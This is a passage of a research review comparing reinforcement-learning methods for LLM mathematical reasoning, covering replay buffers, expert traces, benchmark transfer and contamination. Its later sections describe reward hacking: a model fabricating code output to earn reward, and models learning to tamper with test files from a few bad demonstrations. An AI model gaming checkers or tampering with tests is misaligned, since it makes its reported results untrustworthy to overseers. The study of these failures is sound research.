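| Rollouts stored | Ordinary replay | DyJR's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only from problems with eight successes in eight | 30.1 | 30.4 |
| By DyJR's rule | 32.6 | 34.1 |

The storage rule adds 2.5 to 3.7 points, and the switch from copying to preserving adds at most 1.5. All of these figures except the 1.5 come from single runs. Raising the memory's age limit from 16 steps to 64 lowered the score from 32.9 to 30.9.

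The early quota had a large effect. Storing 5% from the start, instead of 20% for the first 20 steps, cut the score to 31.3, even though the buffer had deleted every rollout from those steps by about step 28 of 240. If the drop isn't due to chance, the model doesn't recover the variety it loses at the beginning, which fits the early drop in entropy that Xu and colleagues measured.

To test variety directly, *DyJR* sampled 16 solutions to each of 50 problems and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, group them by strategy. The starting model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the GRPO model on 12% and the DyJR model on 58%. The count includes coherent strategies that gave wrong answers, so losing some of that variety may not matter. The comparison also leaves out ExGRPO and RLEP, so it doesn't show whether ordinary replay narrows a model more than DyJR does.

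In a controlled test on writing database queries, a model first learned five labelled ways to answer. After GRPO, it used only one of them across 32 attempts on 95% of questions, while after DyJR it used at least two on 89%. With ordinary training on database queries, DyJR also scored higher than GRPO on the BIRD benchmark, by 3.3 points at pass@1 and 4.5 at pass@16. In mathematics, its pass@k on Beyond AIME, a set of very hard problems, stayed above GRPO's up to 1,024 attempts. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO, by contrast, left its average score unchanged.

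### Penalties for repeated mistakes

MEDS, the method in *The Past Is Not Past*, stores a description of every wrong rollout for each problem and groups similar ones. If a new wrong rollout falls into a group, MEDS lowers its reward to encourage the model to try something else after it has made the same mistake several times.

Comparing full solutions would be slow, so MEDS looks at the first token of the final answer. A network processes text in layers, and MEDS records the score this token gets at each of the last 14. Liu and colleagues argue that solutions with similar reasoning leave similar patterns in these scores. If a rollout belongs to a group of $n$ mistakes, its reward becomes

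$$R-\min\big(0.1\log(n+1),\;0.2\big).$$

For Qwen3-8B, both constants are a fifth as large.

The penalty is 0.11 for a group of two and reaches its limit at seven. The model writes 16 rollouts per problem, so a common mistake can reach the limit in a single batch, after which repeating it doesn't increase the penalty. The long record probably matters mainly for rarer mistakes that build up over several passes through the data.

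Liu and colleagues prove that penalising repeated errors can't lower the expected score after an idealised update. But penalising every wrong answer equally would also move probability towards correct answers, so the proof doesn't show any benefit from keeping a record of past errors.

The fairest comparison is with DAPO, on which MEDS builds.

| Model | Pass@1, DAPO | Pass@1, MEDS | Pass@128, DAPO | Pass@128, MEDS |
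|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 52.5 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 84.6 |

The paper's headline gains use different baselines, with 4.13 points in pass@1 measured against the untrained Qwen3-1.7B and 4.37 points in pass@128 measured against DAPO. Compared with DAPO, MEDS clearly raises the number of solvable problems only on Qwen3-8B, where more than half of the gain comes from OlympiadBench. On Qwen3-1.7B it mainly makes the model more reliable. Training with DAPO lowered that model's pass@1, which suggests that the baseline wasn't well tuned. An entropy-based version of GRPO had a slightly lower pass@128 than plain GRPO on all three models, so penalising particular mistakes at least looks more promising than adding randomness.

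### The measure behind each claim

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| LUFFY keeps exploring during training | Token entropy |
| OPEFO widens exploration | Token entropy, pass@k up to 64 |
| PrefixRL makes more problems solvable (Setlur and colleagues) | Pass@k up to 64 on competition problems |
| POPE's hints make more hard problems solvable | Pass@16 on its training problems |
| DyJR preserves alternative solutions (*DyJR*) | Token probabilities, strategy counts on 50 problems, pass@k up to 1,024 |
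| MEDS makes the model try new approaches (Liu and colleagues) | Pass@128, diversity of sampled solutions |

PrefixRL has the strongest evidence that it lets a model solve more problems, because its pass@k lead grows with k on problems outside the training set. DyJR has the strongest evidence of preserving different strategies, although the model still used fewer of them than before training. LUFFY's entropy curves don't establish either claim. SFT followed by RL has the highest mathematics average among the expert-trace methods on the common test bed, but its published scores measure only single attempts, so it could have a lower pass@64 than a method it beats at pass@1.

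## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

The mathematics scores compared so far measure how well a model solves new problems of the kind it trained on. They don't show whether the model also reasons better about chemistry or law, or how much it has memorised from the expert's solutions or its own stored ones.

Among the usual benchmarks, AIME 2025 is the best test of whether the gains carry over to new problems of the same kind. The exam took place in February 2025, after the release of both Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1, so neither model can have trained on it. Corrected SFT followed by RL scored 29.8% there, solving about two more of the 30 problems than LUFFY and about four more than on-policy RL. Expert traces therefore seem to teach some mathematics that applies beyond the training problems.

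Most papers test performance in other fields with ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The training data contain only mathematics, so a gain on these tests must come from better general reasoning or better habits in answering exam questions.

### The scores outside mathematics

All the trained models below started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The corrected scores come from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* and are averages over three training runs.

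| Training | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | about 11 | about 20 |
| None | 18.2 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| On-policy RL (Yan and colleagues) | 82.3 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| On-policy RL (Zhan and colleagues) | 82.6 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| ExGRPO | 84.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 | 58.3 |
| SFT, first published | 75.2 | 24.7 | 42.7 | 47.5 |
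| SFT then RL, first published | 72.4 | 24.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| SFT, corrected | 82.5 | 24.6 | 50.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT then 50 steps of RL, corrected | 84.0 | 39.6 | 53.9 | 59.2 |
| SFT then 500 steps of RL, corrected | 84.0 | 40.6 | 55.1 | 59.9 |
| RL with a plain SFT loss | 71.2 | 23.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LUFFY, published | 80.5 | 39.9 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, published, longer training | 81.8 | 49.0 | 54.7 | 61.8 |
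| LUFFY, reproduced | 81.4 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, published | 81.6 | 43.1 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| ReLIFT, reproduced | 80.7 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 84.0 | 39.1 | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| HPT, published | 81.6 | 42.9 | 52.5 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, published | 85.3 | 46.4 | 55.9 | 62.5 |

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 40 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and a standard error below half a point. Each test counts for a third of the average, so the ranking often depends on GPQA-Diamond, the noisiest test. For example, SRFT's average is 2.6 points higher than that of SFT followed by RL, and three quarters of that lead comes from about a dozen GPQA-Diamond questions.

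Most of the methods that include RL score between 56 and 60, and the scores are too noisy to tell which of these methods transfers best.

### LUFFY against different baselines

Yan and colleagues highlight a 6.2-point gain for LUFFY outside mathematics. This is its lead over OpenReasoner-Zero, an earlier published model trained on different data. LUFFY scored 57.8, and the size of its lead varies widely with the baseline used.

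| LUFFY compared with | Baseline's average | LUFFY's lead |
|---|---|---|
| SFT then RL, first published | 44.8 | +13.0 |
| SFT, first published | 47.5 | +10.3 |
| OpenReasoner-Zero | 51.6 | +6.2 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.4 | +5.4 |
| On-policy RL, same study | 57.3 | +0.5 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 59.9 | −2.1 |
| SRFT | 62.5 | −4.7 |

The comparison between LUFFY and on-policy RL from the same study is the most informative about expert traces, because both runs used the same starting model, problems and number of steps. LUFFY showed almost no gain overall: it scored 3.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro, more than chance in the choice of questions would explain, but slightly lower on the other two tests. OpenReasoner-Zero scored 58.7 on MMLU-Pro, higher than any model in the main table.

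LUFFY scored 61.8 after 860 training steps, while the on-policy baseline was trained for 500. About three quarters of the improvement over the shorter run comes from 18 more correct answers on GPQA. Zhan and colleagues also continued training a LUFFY model with on-policy RL and no further expert traces, and it reached 60.7. Much of the gain may therefore come from more training rather than more expert traces. The same on-policy run lowered the model's mathematics score, so scores on mathematics and on other tasks can move in opposite directions.

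With the baselines corrected, SFT followed by RL scores 15.1 points higher than its first published version on tasks outside mathematics, compared with 8.8 points in mathematics. The corrected recipe transfers at least as well as on-policy RL, whereas the original results suggested that imitation ruins transfer.

### Where ExGRPO's average gain comes from

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ExGRPO scored 1.9 points above on-policy RL. Zhan and colleagues advertise an average gain of 7.6 points over five models.

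| Starting model | On-policy RL | ExGRPO | Gain | Gain without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4 | 58.3 | +1.9 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.9 | 40.2 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 62.2 | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 30.8 | +29.6 | +40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.9 | 52.0 | +7.1 | +3.1 |
| LUFFY model, trained further | 60.7 | 60.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

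The five models gain an average of 9.2 points outside mathematics. The advertised average gains, 7.6 points outside mathematics and 3.5 in mathematics, match the results only if the LUFFY model is counted as a sixth. With or without it, about two thirds of the total gain outside mathematics comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which on-policy RL collapsed. The other four models gain 4.1 points on average.

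Even that smaller figure depends heavily on answers that earned no credit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored exactly 0 on GPQA both before training and after on-policy RL. A model guessing at random would get all 198 questions wrong less than once in $10^{24}$ attempts, so Llama must have given answers that the scoring program couldn't read, or no answers. After ExGRPO it scored 15.2, still below chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2 on GPQA after on-policy RL and 36.9 after ExGRPO, and this difference accounts for nearly all of that model's gain. Excluding both GPQA and the collapsed model, ExGRPO's average lead is 1.8 points.

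The Llama-3.1-8B result probably reflects the same problem. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, rose from 0.2 before training to 59.0 after ExGRPO. Training on mathematics can't have taught it that much science, so it must have learned to give answers in the required form. This is a useful gain that on-policy RL failed to achieve, but it isn't a transfer of reasoning.

Average scores differ more between variants of ExGRPO than between ExGRPO and on-policy RL. With slightly narrower sampling around medium difficulty, ExGRPO's average fell to 54.8, below the on-policy score of 56.4. The whole drop came from ARC-Challenge, where the score fell from 84.7 to 72.9, while GPQA rose by three points. This drop, like the one in the variant's mathematics score, is more likely due to variation between training runs than to the narrower sampling. If that variation can lower a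 run's ARC-Challenge score by twelve points, ExGRPO's 1.9-point lead over on-policy RL in a single run is weak evidence of a real gain.

In a separate comparison that used RePO's data and settings, ExGRPO averaged 52.3 on these tests and RePO's released model 46.8.

### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a navigation task and a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. They then changed the rules, for example by counting a king as 13 instead of 10. RL improved performance under the changed rules, while SFT made it worse. But their model needed some SFT before it could answer in a form that RL could reward.

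The first published results on the common test bed seemed consistent with this, with SFT scoring 9.8 points below on-policy RL outside mathematics. Correcting SFT halves the gap to 4.9 points, all of it from GPQA. On the two larger tests, corrected SFT, which makes three passes through the expert's solutions, does no worse than Yan and colleagues' on-policy model. It scores 82.5 against 82.3 on ARC-Challenge and 50.2 against 49.3 on MMLU-Pro.

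On GPQA, corrected SFT scores 24.6, about what guessing would give, and 50 steps of RL on mathematics problems raise this to 39.6. Such short training is very unlikely to teach a model graduate-level science. More likely, the model already knew enough but often failed to give an answer, perhaps because its reasoning exceeded the 8,192-token limit. Reading the failed answers would settle this. If this explanation is right, the SFT model scored poorly because it often didn't finish its answers, a problem RL fixes, and the low score is only weak evidence of memorisation.

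In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning paths that models take through mathematics problems before and after each kind of training. RL reduced the variety of wrong solutions, while SFT increased the variety of correct ones. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only memorises, since a model that recited stored solutions wouldn't gain new correct paths. Together, the two effects help explain why the two stages work well in sequence. But the comparison covers only mathematics, so it doesn't refute the finding about changed rules.

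The results are compatible if the effect of SFT depends on its data. In the card game, every training example followed one fixed rule, so a model could do well by learning to apply that rule every time. The 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions cover many kinds of problem and include checking and changes of approach, so learning a single rule is not enough. None of these studies tests this explanation directly by varying only the breadth of the data.

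### How a model could overfit to an expert or a buffer

A model can imitate the length and phrasing of expert solutions without learning the reasoning that made them work. Yan and colleagues found that their SFT model wrote especially long answers when it was wrong. The model trained by RL with an added SFT loss wrote even longer solutions than the expert's. In one example, about dividing a polygon with 2,006 sides into triangles, the SFT model kept restating definitions, then repeated words until it reached the length limit.

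Yan and colleagues also measured pass@8 at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. SFT and LUFFY did about equally well at a temperature of 0.1. At higher temperatures LUFFY and on-policy RL improved, while SFT got worse. They conclude that the SFT model had memorised reasoning patterns, because small departures from those patterns led it to make mistakes. But the SFT model was trained with the faulty software, and a badly trained model would also be fragile. Nobody has repeated the temperature test with corrected SFT.

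**Replaying the same traces.** ExGRPO gives a model little opportunity to learn to recite a few old solutions from its replay buffer. It draws 64 stored traces per step, or at most 44,800 over a 700-step run. The buffer held 202,011 traces at the end, so the model can have replayed no more than 22% of them. The greater risk is that ExGRPO prefers the trace that is least surprising under the current model. Training on that trace makes it even less surprising, so ExGRPO tends to choose it again.

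There is little evidence of actual harm. When Zhan and colleagues returned some fully solved problems to training, the average score outside mathematics fell from 58.3 to 57.1, which is within the noise. Replay also did slightly worse overall than on-policy RL when both continued from the LUFFY model. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of fresh problems, but replay scored higher on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro and fell behind overall only because of GPQA.

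The clearest signs of overfitting come from small training sets. In the PrefixRL experiments, imitating 1,000 solutions narrowed the model's range of answers, and in the POPE experiments, imitating human solutions to 256 hard problems lowered the AIME 2025 score. Ordinary RL on those 256 problems did not lower that score, but little of its gain carried over to AIME. More of the gain carried over when RL included hints, so hints helped the model learn something more general than the answers to those problems.

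### New facts instead of new problems

Zhan and colleagues ran a small test of whether ExGRPO works when a model trains directly on tasks outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,000 chat prompts, using scores from a reward model instead of right-or-wrong checks. The model averaged 21.7 on three tests of chat and instruction-following, compared with 20.0 when trained with GRPO.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) applies mixed-policy training to facts. A model cannot work out an unfamiliar person's birth year by reasoning, so all its rollouts fail and ordinary RL has nothing to reward. The training has three stages and uses an algorithm called Golden-GRPO, which adds a correct "golden" answer to eight rollouts.

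1. The model turns each sentence of a document into simple questions and answers, and SFT trains it on them.
2. With the document in view, the model writes more varied questions, many of which combine several facts, and answers them.
3. Golden-GRPO trains it on these questions without the document.

For the golden answer's tokens $y_t$, the objective contains

$$A^*\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

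which is an SFT loss multiplied by the answer's advantage $A^*$. There is no importance ratio, so a token the model finds unlikely keeps its full weight, unlike in LUFFY. The reward has a maximum of 2, made up of 0.5 for format, up to 0.5 for overlap with the golden answer and 1 for containing the key fact. If the golden answer earns the full 2 and all eight rollouts earn only 0.5, its advantage is 1.33. Once every rollout earns the full reward, the advantage is zero and imitation stops.

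Hou and colleagues built two benchmarks. BLANK contains 776 documents with information the model lacks, and COUNTER contains 252 documents that contradict information it learned earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of questions for which the old information reappeared in at least one of five answers.

| Training | BLANK, one fact | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | COUNTER, average | Old belief returns |
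|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Tuning, an earlier SFT method | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| SFT in the third stage | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| GRPO in the third stage | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 24.9 |
| LUFFY in the third stage | 35.2 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Golden-GRPO | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 43.7 | 24.1 |
| No training, document in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 2.5 |

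Self-Tuning recalled single facts slightly better than Golden-GRPO, but Golden-GRPO did far better on questions that required combining facts or drawing an inference. Training the SFT methods for up to 50 passes didn't close the gap. These results support a version of the memorise-or-generalise claim in which SFT ties a fact to the form of its training question and mixed-policy RL makes the fact easier to use elsewhere. GRPO's low figure in the last column shows that a model can lose an old belief without learning the new one.

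This test is narrower than a test of transfer to another field, because every fact in its questions also appeared in training documents. Part of the gain may come from the RL prompt, which instructs the model to recall relevant facts before answering. Golden-GRPO's average lead over Self-Tuning on COUNTER was only 3.2 points on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 19.1 on Qwen3-4B. Hou and colleagues tested only one round of new facts, and repeated updates might erase earlier facts.

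LUFFY's middling result fits the earlier evidence that its imitation is too weak when the model lacks the expert's knowledge. Golden-GRPO, like HPT, applies imitation at full strength where the model fails.

### Contamination and rewards that shouldn't work

Another problem with Qwen2.5 models is that some of the test questions were probably in their pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, while Llama-3.1-8B rarely did. Qwen could not do this on problems published after its release.

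*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by about 21 points on MATH-500 when RL rewarded its answers at random, and by about 29 points when RL rewarded correct answers. Llama models didn't benefit in the same way. RL can therefore raise Qwen's scores by bringing out what the model already does well, even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are right.

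Both findings mainly undermine comparisons with the untrained model. Comparisons between two methods that start from the same Qwen model are more reliable because both share its contamination, though one method may simply be better at drawing out remembered answers. Results on Llama are a useful check, but Limozin and colleagues report only its mathematics scores, so the two-stage recipe's transfer to other fields is untested outside Qwen.

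Neither finding shows that ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Pro is contaminated, but all three were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math. Researchers shuffle the answer options on these tests, which stops a model from relying on a remembered letter but not from recognising the text of the right answer. They could test transfer better by using recent questions with open answers, reporting how many responses the scoring program couldn't read, and repeating the training with several seeds.

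## Whether guidance and replay reinforce wrong reasoning that earns reward

The scores compared so far and the training reward all count right answers. Yan and colleagues write that such a reward largely avoids reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. They are mostly right about the checking program, which is hard to fool in mathematics. But a lucky solution earns the same reward as a sound one, and if it enters a replay buffer or a collection of expert traces, the model can train on it many times.

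### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors. When a rule-based checker accepts a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99% of the time. It more often errs by rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form, which happens to 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. These rejections keep some good solutions out of a replay buffer but don't add bad ones.

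A rare checker error can still do great harm if the model can learn to trigger it. In one controlled experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword, and the model's true pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The model did not learn to exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that training strengthens a trick more when it works on many problems, and that this effect disappears if each problem gets its own copy of the model.

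Checkers that are language models are easier to exploit than rule-based ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model fine-tuned as a checker did well on fixed test data, but the model in training learned to fool it and training collapsed. The rule-based checker stayed stable. Yan and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both use a rule-based checker, which keeps this risk small on the common test bed. The risk is larger in programming and tool use. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker with generated inputs before training starts.

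Replay is particularly vulnerable to wrong reference answers. If the reference is wrong, every rollout that earns reward is wrong too, so the buffer holds only wrong solutions to that problem. Yan and colleagues reduced this risk in the shared training set by keeping only problems on which DeepSeek-R1's answer matched the reference.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a model solves a problem by sound reasoning with probability $s$ and reaches the right answer by luck with probability $g$. The lucky share of its successes is

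$$\frac{g}{g+s}.$$

If $g$ is 0.2%, luck accounts for under 1% of successes when $s$ is 30%, but two thirds when $s$ is 0.1%. The rare successes that replay is meant to save are therefore the most likely to be flawed. PrefixRL's training traces carry the same risk, because Setlur and colleagues collected them from problems that the model had already failed 512 times.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in correct rollouts from three models, and found them in 20% to 40% of those rollouts. These flawed successes were most common on problems the model seldom solved, as the formula predicts. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary RL, its accuracy rose but the flawed share of its successes stayed at about 30%.

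Zhan and colleagues used the same judge in their ExGRPO study. They had noticed that models often wrote unnecessary code in answers to mathematics problems, so they compared rollouts with and without such code. The table gives the percentage of rollouts whose reasoning the judge considered valid.

| Problems, by the model's success rate | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.4 | 61.9 |
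| Medium | 64.7 | 54.5 |
| Hard | 56.1 | 47.4 |

Rollouts with code also had higher entropy, for example 0.14 compared with 0.07 on medium problems. Zhan and colleagues think the model uses code as a shortcut when it can't work out a full argument. In one of their examples, which earned the full reward, the model has to find the side of a triangle, and the correct answer is 25. It writes code for an equation that has no real solution, then reports that the program printed 25. Zhan and colleagues describe no step that runs the code, so the model apparently made up the output.

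The paper warns of a snowball effect, in which replaying rollouts that earn reward despite wrong reasoning teaches the model to produce more of them. The figures in the table show that such rollouts occur and often include code. But they come from ordinary on-policy training, which has no replay buffer, so they don't show that replay makes these rollouts more common. The paper attributes the model's habit of writing code to high-entropy traces in the buffer, but doesn't report how often the model wrote code before and after replay.

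The closest test is a version of ExGRPO that replays each problem's highest-entropy trace. It scored about the same in mathematics as a version that replays a random trace, and slightly higher than on-policy RL. Replay that badly damaged the model's reasoning would probably have lowered the score, although the test measured only final answers. This evidence doesn't establish the snowball effect, though it remains a reasonable worry.

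### How far to trust the judge

One of the solutions that Qwen3-32B marked as correct claims that 27 times any whole number is odd, which is false for every even number. The conclusion still follows from the rest of the argument, but the judge was asked whether the reasoning was free of errors.

The judge may also be too strict. Its instructions count missing steps as errors, so it could reject a short but sound solution. Ding and colleagues found that many models are overcritical in this task, flagging trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. They checked some verdicts by hand, whereas Zhan and colleagues report no human check. Both groups used the same judge, so their agreement that correct answers often come from flawed reasoning is not independent confirmation.

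The gap between the percentages for rollouts with and without code is more reliable than the percentages themselves if the judge makes the same mistakes on both groups. But the judge may make different mistakes on rollouts with code, because code makes an answer longer and gives the judge more to mark as wrong.

An unreliable judge can still be a useful filter. Suppose 30% of rollouts with correct answers have flawed reasoning, and the judge rejects 80% of these but also 15% of the sound ones. It would reject 34.5% of the rollouts overall, which is close to the true flawed share, although about 30% of those rejections would be mistaken. Only about 9% of the rollouts it passed would be flawed.

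### A lucky success before and after storage

Suppose a flawed method reaches the right answer 2% of the time, and no other method works yet. Eight fresh rollouts contain an average of

$$8 \times 0.02 = 0.16$$

rewarded examples of the method. If one lucky rollout is already in the buffer and training replays it beside seven fresh ones, the average is

$$1 + 7 \times 0.02 = 1.14,$$

about seven times as many. This count leaves out the size of each advantage, changes in the model and the choice of what to replay.

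Under Dr. GRPO, the rewarded rollouts have an expected total advantage of 0.14 in the fresh group and 0.96 in the replay group, seven times as much. But ExGRPO's shaping cuts the weight of a replayed token to about a twelfth if the token's probability hasn't changed. The replay group's total then falls to 0.17, only 1.3 times the fresh group's. Even if every replayed token had the highest weight that shaping allows, the ratio would be 2.3.

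Replay also brings a problem back more often. Late in training, Zhan and colleagues' buffer held roughly 11,000 problems. With 64 draws per step, each returned about every 175 steps, whereas on-policy RL returns to each problem about every 350 steps. If we include the fresh visits that ExGRPO also makes, a lucky method already in the buffer gets about three times as much reinforcement as in on-policy RL. We estimated this from the algorithm rather than measuring it, and we assumed traces of equal length.

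If the model learns a sound method, more fresh rollouts succeed and the lucky trace's advantage shrinks. If the flawed method becomes more common instead, each later group contains more examples of it, which is the snowball effect. Selection could also replace the lucky trace, but only if the buffer contains a better one.

### Flawed expert traces

Yan and colleagues selected expert traces only by length and final answer, so a trace with invalid reasoning can enter LUFFY's training data and receive the full reward. As with replay, each problem gets one guaranteed success alongside seven fresh rollouts. LUFFY limits the weight of each expert token to 0.25, but it reuses the same trace every time it revisits the problem and never replaces it with a better one. SFT gives every token full weight, so SFT followed by RL may copy an expert's errors more strongly.

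It is unclear how much harm this does in mathematics. Ding and colleagues call a solution flawed if any step is invalid, so many of DeepSeek-R1's long traces would probably count, because they include false starts that the model later corrects. Learning to notice and correct errors is useful. Traces in which the model guesses the answer and then invents an argument for it are more worrying, and checking the final answer can't distinguish them from traces with corrected errors.

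A programming experiment provides direct evidence that a few bad demonstrations can matter. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the files that test the answer, so a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by tampering.

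They then trained models on these solutions by SFT, followed by RL. Before RL, the models almost never tampered. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to tamper in 80% to 90% of attempts, though neither had learned to do so from RL without first training on the solutions. Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered at all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on a standard programming benchmark, where the share of its apparently successful solutions that it obtained by cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

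When Khalifa and colleagues removed the bad demonstrations before SFT, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried. So a small part of the data caused the tampering, and inspecting the model after SFT would not have revealed the problem.

The result doesn't directly apply to LUFFY or ExGRPO. Khalifa and colleagues trained in two stages, and they point out that answer matching in mathematics offers no comparable loophole. A flawed argument is also less general than tampering, which works on every puzzle. Mixed-policy training or replay might amplify flawed mathematical reasoning in the same way, but this is an inference.

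Yan and colleagues also use "hacking" to describe how plain mixing tends to reinforce mainly the expert tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This involves no undeserved reward. Policy shaping counters the tendency, but it does not address flawed reasoning and could even help the model learn an unusual but invalid step.

### Prefixes that contain the answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then generates many more tokens checking it. PrefixRL uses prefixes that contain up to 80% of a stored trace, so some may already include the answer. The model can then earn the reward by copying that answer.

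Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight copy an answer leaked in the prefix, while the other four reason further and get it wrong. Copying has an advantage of +0.5 and reasoning further has −0.5, so training reinforces copying. Once all eight copy, every advantage is zero, and further rollouts from that prefix provide no training signal. This limits the damage from one leaked answer, but the model may already have learned to stop checking.

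RGPO could have a similar problem when it reveals the last part of a reference solution. POPE is less exposed because it uses the shortest prefix that leads to a success. PrefixRL trains only on the continuation, so it never directly rewards the model for writing a flawed prefix.

These risks are all inferred from how the methods work, and none is a measured effect. PrefixRL's models improved on problems without a prefix, so they can't have learned mainly to copy. A developer could test each prefix by asking the model to answer immediately after it. If the model is usually right without further reasoning, the prefix reveals too much.

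### Keeping bad successes out

ExGRPO's main safeguard is to replay the trace with the lowest entropy among those for the same problem. If the model has solved a problem only once, by luck, there is no other trace to choose. Low entropy is also a poor sign of sound reasoning once the model has learned an exploit, because it then follows the exploit with confidence, and selecting for low entropy might favour it. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with SFT and RL tampered in 96% of attempts when it always chose its most likely token and in 85% when it sampled more freely.

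Delaying replay until 35% of a batch's rollouts are right can still let in lucky successes, because a batch can meet that threshold while the model solves some of its problems only by luck. Ding and colleagues also found that the share of successes with flawed reasoning stayed nearly constant during training, which suggests that waiting does little to improve the reasoning in the average success.

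Retiring fully solved problems leaves in those that a model can solve by guessing. One of Zhan and colleagues' training problems offers four possible answers. A model that guesses among them succeeds 25% of the time, so ExGRPO treats the problem as partly learned and gives it 97% as much weight as one solved half the time. The chance that eight guesses are all right is about one in 65,000, so ExGRPO would almost never retire the problem.

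Rechecking stored traces helps only if the new check is better, because the same program would give the same result. Khalifa and colleagues used a better check when they filtered their demonstrations by whether the model had really solved the puzzle. Occasional checks during training are weaker. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a trusted checker every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Deleting old traces, as DyJR does after eight steps, at least limits how long a bad one can last.

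Judging the reasoning addresses the problem most directly. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one sound success, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.5, so the flawed successes have a positive advantage. With five sound successes, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the mean is +0.5, so the flawed successes have a negative advantage. The method therefore reinforces flawed successes early in training, when the model has few sound ones to learn from, and discourages them later.

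In experiments on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, this lowered the share of successes that relied on flawed reasoning and improved results on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, while adding less than 20% to training time. Penalising flawed successes fully from the start also led to better final scores than ordinary RL, but the model improved more slowly at first. These results are stronger evidence than anything in the ExGRPO paper that flawed successes hold training back, though the labels used to train the judge came from Qwen3-32B.

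A reward for reasoning can also be exploited. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out steps it was unsure of. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time reduced exploitation compared with one that agreed 76% to 82% of the time, but didn't eliminate it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead adds a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations. This discouraged tampering in the Countdown-Code puzzles even though 10% of the demonstrations contained it, but the paper doesn't claim it always will.

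The judge could select which stored traces to replay, while the answer checker alone sets the reward. The model would then earn nothing directly by fooling the judge, although a trace that fooled it would still be replayed. ExGRPO replays 64 traces per step and samples 960 new rollouts, so judging only the replayed traces would require about a fifteenth as many judgments as judging every new rollout.
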